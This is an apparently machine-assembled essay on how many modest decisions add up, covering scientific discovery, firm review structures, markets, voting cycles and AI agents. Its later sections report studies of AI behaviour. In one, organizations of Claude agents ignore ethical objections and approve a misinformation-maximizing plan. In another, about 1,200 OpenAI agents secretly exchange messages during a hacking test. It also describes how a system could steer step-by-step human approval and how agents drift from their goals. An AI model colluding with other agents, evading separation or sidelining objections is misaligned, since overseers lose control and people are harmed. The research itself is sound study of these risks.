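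Kuhn raised a similar doubt about scientific discoveries. Joseph Priestley and Carl Wilhelm Scheele both isolated oxygen in the 1770s, and Lemley lists this as a multiple. But Priestley thought the gas was ordinary air with a substance called phlogiston removed, while Antoine Lavoisier made it part of a new theory of combustion. In a 1959 essay, Kuhn argued that the supposed co-discoverers of energy conservation had mostly found different pieces of the later theory.

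A broader description makes a discovery look easier. Many people were close to building some kind of powered aeroplane, fewer were close to working out how to control one, and perhaps only the Wrights would have linked the wings to the rudder as they did. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) suggests looking at individual theorems, since it should be easier to tell whether two people proved the same theorem than whether they developed the same whole theory, such as calculus.

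The right level of detail depends on the question. If the question is whether ordinary inventors would have produced powered flight, it doesn't matter whether they would have used ailerons or wing twisting. But a safety guarantee has to cover side effects, which can differ greatly between two designs that do the same job.

### How often it happens

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to count singletons as well as multiples. The table shows the rates Clancy takes or estimates from them.

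| Evidence | Share with independent discovery |
|---|---|
| Scientists' reports of being beaten to their current result, 1966 | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | up to 5.6% |
| US patent applications that led to disputes over who invented first, 1998–2014 | about 0.02% |

The protein figure, from Hill and Stein, is probably the most reliable. Structural biologists normally deposit a finished model in a shared database before they publish, and it stays confidential until then. The database therefore records teams that were working on the same protein even if one was beaten to publication. The first row, which Clancy derives from Hagstrom's survey of 1,947 academics, relies on what they remembered and were willing to report. The patent figure counts only cases that became formal disputes, so it may miss much independent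 invention.

Bikard searched a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers for pairs that later authors often cite together in the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs, many of them published back to back in the same journal. The method identifies convincing cases of simultaneous discovery but doesn't measure how often it happens, because the search only finds papers with enough citations.

If every protein structure were equally likely to attract a team, a rate of 2.9% would imply a μ of about 0.06 over the time a project takes. For every structure that somebody solved, about 16 equally accessible ones would have gone unsolved in the same period. The historical lists fit a much higher average of one. The difference makes sense if important problems attract more people. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and much rarer for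 the rest.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, analysed more than 40 million articles and counted papers as multiples if they independently displaced the same earlier work, so that later authors cited them instead of it. They conclude that breakthroughs arise as multiples rather than singular events, which supports Merton's main claim. But the number of discoverers had a longer tail than a single Poisson distribution would, which suggests that some discoveries attract many more attempts than others.

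Two papers that displace the same reference are weaker evidence of simultaneous discovery than two that prove the same result. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) shows that one missing citation can move a paper's disruption score from one end of the scale to the other, and that the score can hide a simultaneous breakthrough if one of the two papers behind it cites the other.

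Clancy also asks how long the world would wait for a discovery if its first discoverer had given up. If the chance that somebody else publishes it stays at 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years is 54–67%. This extrapolation is rough because the annual chance could rise as related knowledge accumulates or fall as researchers move on to other topics.

Periods of political separation offer a more direct test. During the First World War, scientists' citations to work from the other side fell by 85%, and the topics of the two sides' papers grew less similar every year until the war ended, though wartime priorities may explain some of this. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different fields. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis said he had recently taken a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet mathematician,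 and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. Evidently, a step that is short for one community can be long for another that has accumulated different results.

### A wheel that improved without better understanding

Historical cases rarely show what each contributor knew. Researchers in Lille, France, controlled what each participant knew in an experiment with 140 university students. Their wheel had four spokes, each with a movable weight, and rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. Each weight could go in 12 positions, which gives 20,736 possible wheels. The best wheels keep most of the weight near the axle, which makes them easier to spin, but have a centre of mass that gives them a good start.

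The students worked in chains of five. Each had five trials to make the wheel as fast as possible, then passed their last two settings and the resulting speeds to the next student. Each student's pay depended partly on how well the next one did. Students in the first 14 chains passed on nothing else. After their trials, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

The first students' final wheels had an average speed of about a metre every 29 seconds. The fifth students' wheels took about 25 seconds, and the best possible wheel would take about 23. In 25 trials per chain, the students had closed roughly 70% of the gap in speed between the first students' wheels and the best one. Their understanding had not improved. The first students scored 4.6 out of 10 on the prediction test, and the fifth scored 4.5.

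In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a short written theory of what made the wheel fast. Speeds rose at about the same rate as in the chains without theories. Most of the theories covered only one of the two relevant factors or neither, and the students who inherited a one-factor theory mostly tried wheels that fitted it. They learned more about that factor and less about the other.

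The experiment is good evidence that people can improve a design without understanding why it works, if they can copy earlier attempts and measure new ones accurately. Every student except the first in each chain started with two scored examples, much as the language model in FunSearch did. But the students' intuitions led them to try good areas more often than they would have by chance. The experiment also had no group in which one person made all 25 trials, so it can't show how much more a chain achieved than one person would have with the extra practice. Only two factors mattered, far fewer than in a bow or a boat.

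The result is encouraging about what a limited optimizer can achieve, but less encouraging about its safety. The clock measured only speed. If the fastest wheels had also been the most likely to break, the students' measurements would not have shown it, and their understanding of the wheel would have done little to help them predict it.

### How much selection the community adds

A discovery can be likely for a community but unlikely for each of its members. If 10,000 researchers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a breakthrough, the community has a 63% chance of at least one. But it benefits only if somebody can recognize the breakthrough among 10,000 results, which takes about 13 bits of selection. Ten teams with a 1 in 10 chance each have a similar chance of at least one breakthrough, 65%, but picking out one of their results takes only 3.3 bits. Both communities produce simultaneous discoveries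 at similar rates, although the first is doing best-of-10,000 sampling and the second best-of-10.

Real scientific communities select in stages, and the stages differ in strength and accuracy. If a journal's reviewers accept one submission in ten, no kind of paper can be more than ten times as common in the journal as among the submissions. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has the same limit. Reviewers usually judge a written account without repeating the work, so they may favor a persuasive paper over a correct one.

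Replication tests the result itself. Suppose one in ten of the hypotheses scientists test is true, and a study gives a positive result for 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. After one positive study, the hypothesis has a 64% chance of being true. After a successful independent replication, the chance is 97%. Together, the two moderately accurate tests multiply the odds by 256, which is eight bits of evidence.

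That calculation assumes the two studies don't share a mistake. Merton regarded multiples as a form of confirmation, but noted that scientists have sometimes arrived at the same error independently. A flawed instrument or assumption that every laboratory uses has the same effect as a misleading step in a majority vote, and more replications that use it can't remove the error.

Finally, other scientists have to adopt a result before it can support the next step. Merton points out that scientists have often published a finding that nobody noticed until someone else made it again. If each publication has an independent 30% chance of being noticed, the chance that at least one is noticed rises to 51% with two publications and 66% with three. Duplicated work therefore helps later research build on a result even when the first discoverer was right. Adoption also gives later researchers a new starting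 point, so the selection accumulates as it does with a moving reference. An attractive error that enough people adopt can shape the next round of proposals as much as a true result would.

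## Firms, bureaucracies and markets built from ordinary decisions

The managers of a firm can decide who does what and who has to approve it, whereas nobody designs a scientific community's methods of selection as a whole. Ordinary decisions add up in firms through division of labour, where each person does a small part of the work, and through screening, where reviewers choose which proposals go ahead. Competition adds selection among whole organizations, because some firms grow while others close.

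### Dividing the work

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith describes a workshop where ten men divided up the making of pins and produced about 48,000 a day. He thought none of them could have made 20 a day alone. Each man did only a few easy operations, so the gain of at least 240 times per worker came from how somebody had divided the job.

Not every task divides so well. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky contrasts aircraft design with the board game Go. Boeing's engineers can together design a far better airliner than any one of them could alone. But if a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go match in 2010, it could have done little more than find its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion.

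Finding the strongest player in a firm is best-of-n sampling, which has steeply diminishing returns. If skill is normally distributed, the best player among 10,000 employees is about 3.9 standard deviations above average, and hiring another 90,000 people raises that to only about 4.4.

Extra people can't speed up steps that have to happen one after another. If such steps make up 10% of a project, 100 people finish it about nine times as fast as one person, and no number of people can finish it ten times as fast. People working together also have to talk to each other, and the number of possible pairs grows from 45 with ten people to 4,950 with 100.

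A hierarchy reduces the number of conversations, but a warning from the bottom has to pass through every level. If each of five managers passes it on 80% of the time, it reaches the top 33% of the time. *The UFAI among us*, an essay that treats corporations as a kind of artificial intelligence, describes them as good at passing information down and poor at passing it up.

### Two fallible reviewers

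In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), Sah and Stiglitz compare ways of combining reviewers who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones, whereas economists used to assume that organizations choose projects without making mistakes. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) develops the comparison further.

In a "hierarchy", a project needs approval from both of its two reviewers, while in a "polyarchy" approval from either one is enough. If each reviewer independently accepts a project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p).

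Suppose a reviewer accepts 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. The table shows the expected profit from 100 proposals if each good project earns $1 million and each bad one loses $1 million. In the last row, two separate pairs of reviewers consider each project, and it goes ahead if both members of either pair approve.

| Arrangement | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Profit if half are good | Profit if a tenth are good |
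|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% | $25.0m | −$19.0m |
| Polyarchy of two | 96% | 51% | $22.5m | −$36.3m |
| Hierarchy of two | 64% | 9% | $27.5m | −$1.7m |
| Two pairs | 87% | 17% | $34.9m | −$6.8m |

The hierarchy and the polyarchy differ only on projects about which the reviewers disagree. When half the proposals are good, the reviewers disagree on 16 good ones and 21 bad ones. The polyarchy accepts all of these and loses $5 million on them, so the hierarchy does better. If a good project earned $3 million instead, the polyarchy would gain $27 million on them and do better than the hierarchy.

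The pairs beat a single reviewer on both kinds of error. Four such groups of four can be combined in the same way, with each group acting as a single reviewer. The resulting 16 reviewers accept 94% of good projects and 6% of bad ones, and 64 reviewers accept 98.7% and 0.7%. Pairs work here because 80% and 30% lie on either side of 61.8%. Other error rates may need longer hierarchies or more of them. Sah and Stiglitz show that if each reviewer does better than chance, enough layers give perfect screening, and only cost prevents it.

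Review costs rise quickly as reviewers are added. When half of the 100 proposals are good, moving from 16 reviewers to 64 adds $4.9 million in profit. If everyone reads every proposal, the move also adds 4,800 reviews, so it is worthwhile only if each review costs less than about $1,000. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) lists the time people spend making decisions as a drawback of committees. The calculation also assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently, but a misleading sales forecast in a proposal could fool all 64.

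Screening can become very accurate while the accepted proposals stay close to the reference, which here is the stream of all proposals. The 64 reviewers accept about half of the proposals, so no kind of proposal can be more than about twice as common among those accepted as in the full stream. As with a quantilizer, this limit loosens as the accepted share shrinks, so it offers little protection when good proposals are rare.

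The cap also assumes that the mix of proposals stays the same. Sah and Stiglitz point out that people's incentives to develop a project depend partly on its chances of approval. If staff learn that the reviewers like projects with quick returns, they will propose more of them. The next round of screening then starts from a different mix, and the cap for one round no longer limits the total change.

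A hierarchy's mistakes can also persist through its choice of managers. In another of their models, each member of a polyarchy chooses a successor, while the head of a hierarchy chooses both a successor and a new subordinate. The hierarchy is more likely to have two competent managers and also more likely to have two incompetent ones. If average output were the same, a society that dislikes risk would prefer the polyarchy.

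### Markets with random traders

A market can coordinate many decisions without anyone reviewing them all. In a double auction, buyers call out bids, sellers call out offers, and a trade happens when a bid meets an offer. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. The programs had no strategy and learned nothing, but one set had a budget constraint that prevented buyers from paying more than the item was worth to them and sellers from accepting less than their cost.

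Allocative efficiency is the traders' total gain as a share of the maximum possible. With the budget constraint, efficiency came close to 100%. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, regardless of the traders' motives or intelligence.

Suppose an item is worth $10 to one buyer and $6 to another, and one seller can supply it for $2 and another for $8. The best outcome is a single trade between the $10 buyer and the $2 seller, for a gain of $8. If random offers instead match the $10 buyer with the $8 seller, the $6 buyer can still trade with the $2 seller, and the total gain is $6. The $6 buyer and the $8 seller can never trade with each other, because the constraint forbids trading at a loss. Traders who make random offers until no more trades are possible therefore achieve at least 75% of the maximum gain in this market.

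Efficient trades don't guarantee accurate prices. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed that when the supply and demand curves are asymmetric, random traders' average price can differ significantly from the theoretical equilibrium, where supply equals demand. They could predict the size of the difference from probability alone. Inaccurate prices matter outside the auction too, because firms use prices to decide what to make next.

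The original experiment also let its traders keep drawing new random prices, so a bad offer did little harm. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes this feature and finds that the budget constraint is no longer enough to make the market efficient. Learning then raises efficiency a great deal, whereas it slightly lowers efficiency when traders can draw again. Repeated sampling evidently produced some of the efficiency that had seemed to need no intelligence.

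### Which firms survive

Competition can also improve an economy when firms don't know which of their actions will work. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, dropped the assumption that firms maximize profits, because in an uncertain world nobody knows which action will do so. He argued that firms try things for all sorts of reasons, those that make a profit survive even if they could have made more, and others imitate them. He compared this to a plant that grows towards the sunny side of a building without aiming to, because the leaves that happen to get more sun grow faster.

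Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, note that most economic models assume firms maximize profits with full knowledge of their technology and prices. Alchian's argument justifies much less, because it only requires a firm to do well enough to stay in business. A policy that is best for the owners may even shorten a firm's life. For example, a firm that pays out all its spare cash can reward its owners well for years and then fail in a recession that a more cautious rival survives.

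The economist Sidney Winter objected that selection needs something like heredity. Profitable practices can accumulate only if firms keep them up and other firms can copy them, and a firm that succeeded by accident may not know what to repeat. He also argued that selection is weak when competition is weak.

Selection through growth alone is slow. If a firm with 1% of the market grows 2% a year faster than its rivals, it takes about 230 years to reach half the market. With a 10% advantage, it takes 48 years. Improvements spread faster than this only if firms copy one another or open new sites that use their best methods.

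Economists measure the contribution of selection by separating productivity growth within firms from shifts in market share between them. Suppose two firms each have half of a market and one is 20% more productive. If the more productive firm's share rises to three-quarters, average productivity rises by about 4.5%, although neither firm has improved.

Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan made this calculation for US factories between 1977 and 1987. New plants replacing closed ones accounted for about a quarter of productivity growth, and improvements within existing plants accounted for roughly half to two-thirds, depending on the method. In US retailing in the 1990s, they attributed nearly all growth in labour productivity to new shops displacing less productive ones. Selection can therefore account for a large share of an industry's progress, but these figures don't show why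 the better plants and shops were better, and they may have been carefully planned.

### When ordinary decisions add up to damage

Profits and gains from trade leave out costs to other people, which economists call externalities. If a trade gains its partners $2 and causes $3 of smoke damage next door, it still counts as a success in the auction. The harm is separable if every unit of smoke does the same damage, but many externalities are joint harms, where the damage is small until the total passes a threshold.

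Suppose 100 factories share a river that can absorb the waste of 50. Each year, an ordinary manager has a 30% chance of choosing a process that dumps waste. If the managers choose independently, more than 50 factories dump waste and kill the fish about once in 110,000 years. Now suppose that dumping is cheapest, and that each manager follows a quantilizer with q = 0.5 that ranks processes by cost. Each factory then has a 60% chance of dumping waste, and the fish die in 97% of years.

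No factory has made any choice more than twice as likely, and an inspector who read one factory's records would see nothing unusual. Adding reviewers at each factory wouldn't help, since no single plan kills the fish. Somebody, such as a regulator who issues only 50 permits, has to keep track of the total. Sah and Stiglitz mention that such interactions may strengthen the case for hierarchy.

### Whether corporations are already superintelligent

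If ordinary decisions can add up this far, corporations might already be the powerful artificial agents that AI safety researchers worry about. Kuipers (2012) argues that corporations are artificial creatures that act as intelligent agents in society, and that few people recognize this. He considers a robot takeover very unlikely and wants society to define the rights and responsibilities of corporations. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* describes corporations as sociopaths that have done great damage but have also been a great force for good.

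*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argues that organizations qualify as intelligences because they optimize. Economists routinely model organizations as having preferences, and organizations have a lot of power to bring about what they prefer. The essay counts an organization's computers as part of the organization. It responds to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, who had apparently thought that organizations don't qualify because they are less versatile than a human.

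Yudkowsky accepts that corporations are strongly superhuman at work that many people can share. But he argues that big-picture strategy is harder to divide, more like playing Go than designing an aircraft, so a corporation often plans no better than its chief executive and usually worse than its smartest employee. Outsiders can often see a better strategy than the one a corporation is following. A corporation also relies on people who think at human speed and whose brains it can't redesign, whereas an artificial superintelligence could think much faster, enlarge a single mind and improve its own basic algorithms.

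AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* reaches a similar conclusion using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Corporations come closest to the collective kind, though Bostrom reserves even the term "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than any existing human group. In his video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles accepts that thinking of a corporation as an agent is reasonably productive.

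Both sides agree that corporations can do things no individual can, so much of this dispute is about where to draw the line. The evidence from aircraft and pins suggests that ordinary decisions add up to something far beyond any individual's ability when people can divide a problem and test the parts. There is much less evidence that they do so for strategy, where nobody has found a reliable way to combine many people's judgements into one that is better than the best individual's. Yudkowsky points to prediction markets as a partial method for forecasts. In these markets, employees bet on outcomes such as whether a product will ship on time. He says very few firms use them, perhaps because the results often embarrass overconfident managers.

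Internal politics also weakens a corporation in other ways. An executive may give up profit for fear of prosecution, and Arbital notes that the person who breaks the law for a company doesn't receive all the benefit. But such conflicts also limit the harm a company can do. Even a tobacco company's employees would refuse to help destroy humanity, and the company has to deal with governments, rivals and customers as capable as its own staff. Corporations are therefore weak evidence about how safe an equally capable organization would be if its members never disagreed.

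### Organizations of AI agents

Groups of AI agents could avoid some of the problems that hold firms back. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that individually fall short of it. They define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none could produce alone: one plans the report, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse them.

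Agents can exchange information quickly, and one coordinator could deal directly with all of them, without the layers that warnings have to pass through in a human hierarchy. If the agents are copies of one model, they may also have fewer conflicting aims. Tomašev and colleagues think cheap specialists will do much of the work because the most capable models cost too much for most tasks. They warn that nobody may notice at once when a network becomes generally capable, and that responsibility is hard to trace when many agents contribute to an outcome. This argument is about a possible future, and how far it applies depends on how many tasks can be divided as neatly as the financial report.

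Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested how the behaviour of one agent carries over to a group. They gave 12 tasks both to single agents and to organizations of agents built on the same language model. Ten of the tasks were to write business proposals, and were based on real cases of US agencies taking action against companies. One was to propose how a regional bank could raise its profits, based on a case in which the lender Countrywide paid $335 million over discriminatory loans.

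In the consultancy organizations, managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and produced a joint proposal. A language model scored each proposal for business value and for how well it followed Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. The other two tasks were to write a news recommender, which could get more views by promoting misinformation, and a hospital program, which could save money by leaving patients with sepsis untreated.

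The table shows how much higher or lower organizations scored than single agents, on scales from 0 to 1, for two versions of Claude.

| Task | Opus 4.1, business | Opus 4.1, ethics | Opus 4.5, business | Opus 4.5, ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendation | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

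With Opus 4.1, organizations were more effective and less ethical on all three kinds of task. Single agents refused more often, which explained part of the consultancy gap, but 78% of the difference in ethics scores remained when the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters who didn't know which system had written a proposal gave the organizations' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 and the single agents' proposals 0.72.

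Shen and colleagues found two likely causes in the transcripts. The first is that managers split the work into narrow tasks, and agents given one, such as a financial projection, did it without considering the ethical constraints on the whole. An agent working alone saw the whole problem and always reasoned about ethics explicitly. The second is that objections didn't spread. Agents working on their own parts ignored emails that raised ethical concerns, then stopped writing to the agents that had sent them. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. One agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking program still approved another agent's plan to maximize misinformation.

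By cutting out agents that objected, these organizations turned a hierarchy into something close to a polyarchy. Suppose each of ten agents independently refuses a harmful request 10% of the time. If any refusal stopped the work, the organization would refuse 65% of such requests. If the others carry on after a refusal, the work stops only when all ten refuse, or once in ten billion requests. The real difference would be smaller, because copies of one model probably refuse many of the same requests. But the same agents can still form a much safer or a much more dangerous organization depending on what happens after a refusal.

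The gap varied by model and task. With Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared on two kinds of task but stayed the same on news recommendation. GPT-4.1 showed no clear overall gap and had low ethics scores in both arrangements. GPT-5-mini's organizations were less effective than its single agents, partly because the model failed to send emails in the right format. The researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so the experiment can't show how often organizations behave worse in ordinary work. Still, the results show that testing one agent is not enough to establish how a group of its copies will behave.

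A much larger group formed by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a hacking test found a way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The agents were built on strongly trained models, so their success is poor evidence about mild steps.

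## Whether the steps must share an objective

The factory managers who killed the fish had no common plan. Each of them ranked processes by cost, and that shared preference was enough. A short calculation shows how little decisions can have in common and still add up to a large change.

### How weak a common direction can be

Think of each decision as a step of length 1 in a space of possible outcomes. Let r be the correlation between the steps and some fixed direction, so that each step advances r units in that direction on average. The rest of each step goes sideways, and the sideways parts of different steps are independent. After K steps, the process has advanced r·K units. The sideways parts partly cancel, so they add up to a distance of only about

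√((1 − r²) · K).

With r = 0.1, the two distances are equal after 99 steps, at about 10 units each. After 10,000 steps, the process has advanced 1,000 units and is about 100 units off to the side. With r = 0.01, the advance takes about 10,000 steps to overtake the sideways distance.

The common direction is hard to see in individual steps. Two steps that each have a correlation of 0.1 with the same direction have a correlation of only 0.01 with each other, on average. Someone who compared a few steps would probably conclude that they were unrelated.

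### Improvements that lead in circles

Steps may also fail to add up even when each is an improvement by the standard used to judge it. Suppose a reviewer compares two versions of a product at a time and accepts the new one if it is better on at least two of three criteria. The table shows how three versions rank on each criterion.

| Version | Speed | Cost | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
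| B | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| C | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

Suppose version B beats version A on cost and safety, C beats B on speed and safety, and A beats C on speed and cost. A reviewer who approves any change that improves two of these three criteria can keep approving changes forever and repeatedly return to A.

A series of accepted steps can't return to an earlier version if some quantity rises with every step, because returning would mean going back to a lower value. Conversely, if the set of options is finite and no series of accepted steps leads back to its start, we can number the options so that every accepted step goes to a higher number. Steps that never go in circles therefore share an objective in a minimal sense, although it may not be one that anybody chose or measure anything that people want.

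### Where the direction comes from

In the river example, the direction came from the people who proposed the actions. It can also come entirely from an evaluator. Suppose a program proposes one-unit steps in random directions in a space with 100 dimensions, and an evaluator accepts any step that goes even slightly in the right direction. About half the steps pass, and their average correlation with the right direction is 0.08. After 1,000 proposals, the process has advanced about 40 units and moved about 22 sideways. Without the evaluator, it would typically end about 3 units ahead of or behind its starting point. Natural selection and loops such as FunSearch get much of their direction this way.

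The direction can also come from whoever decides which options people compare. Suppose three people divide $300 by majority vote, starting from $100 each, and one of them sets the agenda. She first proposes $199 for herself, $101 for the second person and nothing for the third. She and the second person vote for it. She then proposes $299 for herself, nothing for the second person and $1 for the third, and she and the third person vote for it. If the group can leave money unspent, a proposal of $0, $1 and $2 would win next, because the second and third people would each gain a dollar. Each of the three votes would have made a majority better off, but everyone would end up with less than they had at the start.

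McKelvey's *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) showed that majority voting generally has this problem when policies differ in several respects. According to the explainer *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*, the theorem says that if there is no equilibrium policy, meaning one that no other policy can defeat, then all policies belong to one cycle. McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extends the result to a much wider range of preferences. A series of majority votes can lead from almost any policy to almost any other, including policies that are worse for everyone than some alternative.

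The theorem concerns what an agenda-setter could do if voters always chose the better of the two options in front of them. In the example, the second person could have foreseen the next vote and refused the $101. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller find that the geometry of voters' preferences also limits the agenda-setter. They represent policies as points, and each voter prefers policies closer to their own ideal point. A line is a median line if no more than half of the ideal points lie on either side of it, and the "yolk" is the smallest circle that touches every median line. A winning proposal can be at most two yolk radii further from the yolk's centre than the policy it defeats. If the radius is 1, an agenda-setter needs at least 50 votes to get from the centre to a policy 100 units away. They also find that it is much easier to lead voters towards the centre than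 away from it, so they expect realistic agendas to end somewhere in the middle.

People who approve an AI system's proposals one at a time are like these voters. If their standard allows cycles, the system can determine where the process ends up, even though people approve every step. Comparing each proposal with the starting point as well as with the latest version would help. In the example, a majority would have chosen the original division over either the second or the third proposal. Penalizing a model for diverging from the original model while it trains against a moving reference serves the same purpose.

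### Goals that change

The calculation with r assumes a fixed direction, but a changing goal can sometimes speed up a search. Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) simulated the evolution of systems such as logic circuits while switching from time to time between goals that combined the same subproblems in different ways. For example, a circuit might first have to report whether two pairs of inputs both contain a mismatch, and then whether at least one pair does. A circuit that detects mismatches separately in each pair can meet either goal after a small change. Populations facing such changing goals found solutions faster than populations with a constant goal.

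*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* explains the effect in a simpler system. Under a constant goal, a population can get stuck on a plateau, where small changes make almost no difference to fitness. When the goal switches between two alternatives, the plateaus of one are steep slopes for the other, so the population keeps moving towards a design that can adapt to both. Selection favours this design because it adapts quickly, even though it isn't the best possible one for a single goal. Switching sped up evolution most for the hardest goals.

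The subproblems stayed constant in these experiments. When the goals were random and shared no parts, the usual result was what the paper calls "evolutionary confusion", with no speed-up. *Facilitated Variation* similarly finds that evolved genomes carry information about past goals, which prepares a population only for new goals related to the old ones.

The step calculation gives the same condition in a simple form. If steps alternate between two goals whose directions have a correlation of c, the process advances √((1 + c)/2) units per step along the direction midway between them. This is 0.87 for c = 0.5, 0.71 for unrelated goals (c = 0), and zero for opposite goals (c = −1). If every step has a new, unrelated goal, the total distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The formula shows that related goals don't cancel each other's progress, but it doesn't explain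 why changing goals can be faster than keeping one, since that depends on plateaus.

### Searching for novelty

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, went further and removed the goal from the selection rule. They argue that a score for closeness to a goal can be deceptive. In a maze, for example, a robot that always reduces its straight-line distance to the exit may end up in a dead end, because the route out first leads away from the exit. Their method, called novelty search, rewards behaviour that differs from what the search has already found. *NOVELEAT*, a paper on combining novelty with an objective, gives the score as

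N(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μ_i),

which is the average distance from behaviour x to its k nearest neighbours, including earlier behaviours saved in an archive. Lehman and Stanley report that novelty search significantly outperformed searching for the objective in both of their tasks, navigating mazes and making a simulated two-legged robot walk.

The population had a fixed rule for measuring how different two behaviours were, though it had no fixed destination. People chose that measure and decided what counted as a solution. The choice of measure matters because a search for new behaviour can succeed by covering the whole space of behaviours only if that space is small. If the measure distinguishes 10,000 final positions in a maze, a search can eventually visit nearly all of them. Recording ten positions along the way allows up to 10^40 combinations, and most new behaviours are then new ways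 to wander around.

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* points out that natural evolution, technology, mathematics and art also lack a single fixed goal. This is true of each as a whole, but many individual steps still had to pass a fairly stable test. A proof has to be valid, and a new manufacturing process usually has to be cheaper or better than the old one. These examples therefore show that a process can achieve a lot without aiming at a particular end result, but not that it can do so without any consistent selection.

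Replacing the objective with a novelty score doesn't make a search mild. If novelty is measured against an archive that contains ordinary human behaviour, the highest scores go to behaviour unlike anything people do, where the trusted reference distribution offers the least protection. The outcome is also harder to predict, because a novelty score doesn't specify where the search will end.

### How much of a model's error is random

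An AI system may have a stable goal in its instructions and still pursue it inconsistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving a language model the same question at least 30 times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0, and one whose mistakes are entirely inconsistent has an incoherence of 1.

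For programming tasks, the answers are lists of passed and failed tests. If a model passes a particular test with probability p, its error on that test is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives an incoherence of p, so incoherence is 90% on a test the model passes 90% of the time and zero on a test it never passes. High incoherence means that a model could often fix its failures by trying again, not that it fails often.

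Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, though not every model on every task. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so they split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were much more incoherent but about as accurate as the shorter ones.

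Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors stayed about as inconsistent or became more so, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks of up to 5 million parameters to imitate an optimizer step by step. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

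The paper concludes that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* disputes this, pointing out that Google's Gemma 3 models became less incoherent with size on four of five groups of questions. It also notes that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, but that this doesn't show whether the model can pursue a harmful goal effectively. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the conclusion about reasoning length. Comparing attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but a model may still reason for longer because it is already confused.

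Replying to the first critique, the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured and revised their blog post. They maintained that the link between task length and inconsistent errors was extremely robust. Their measurements support that narrower claim well, but provide much less evidence about whether a very capable system's decisions would add up in a harmful direction, because a small bias can matter a great deal over many decisions.

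### Agents that drift from their goals

Studies of goal drift test whether an agent keeps to its instructions throughout a single long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated stock portfolio. They told each model either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 steps, the model received emails and news articles that promoted the opposite goal but contained no orders to change course. The drift score is how much this pressure reduces the share of the model's budget that goes to stocks that suit its assigned goal. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

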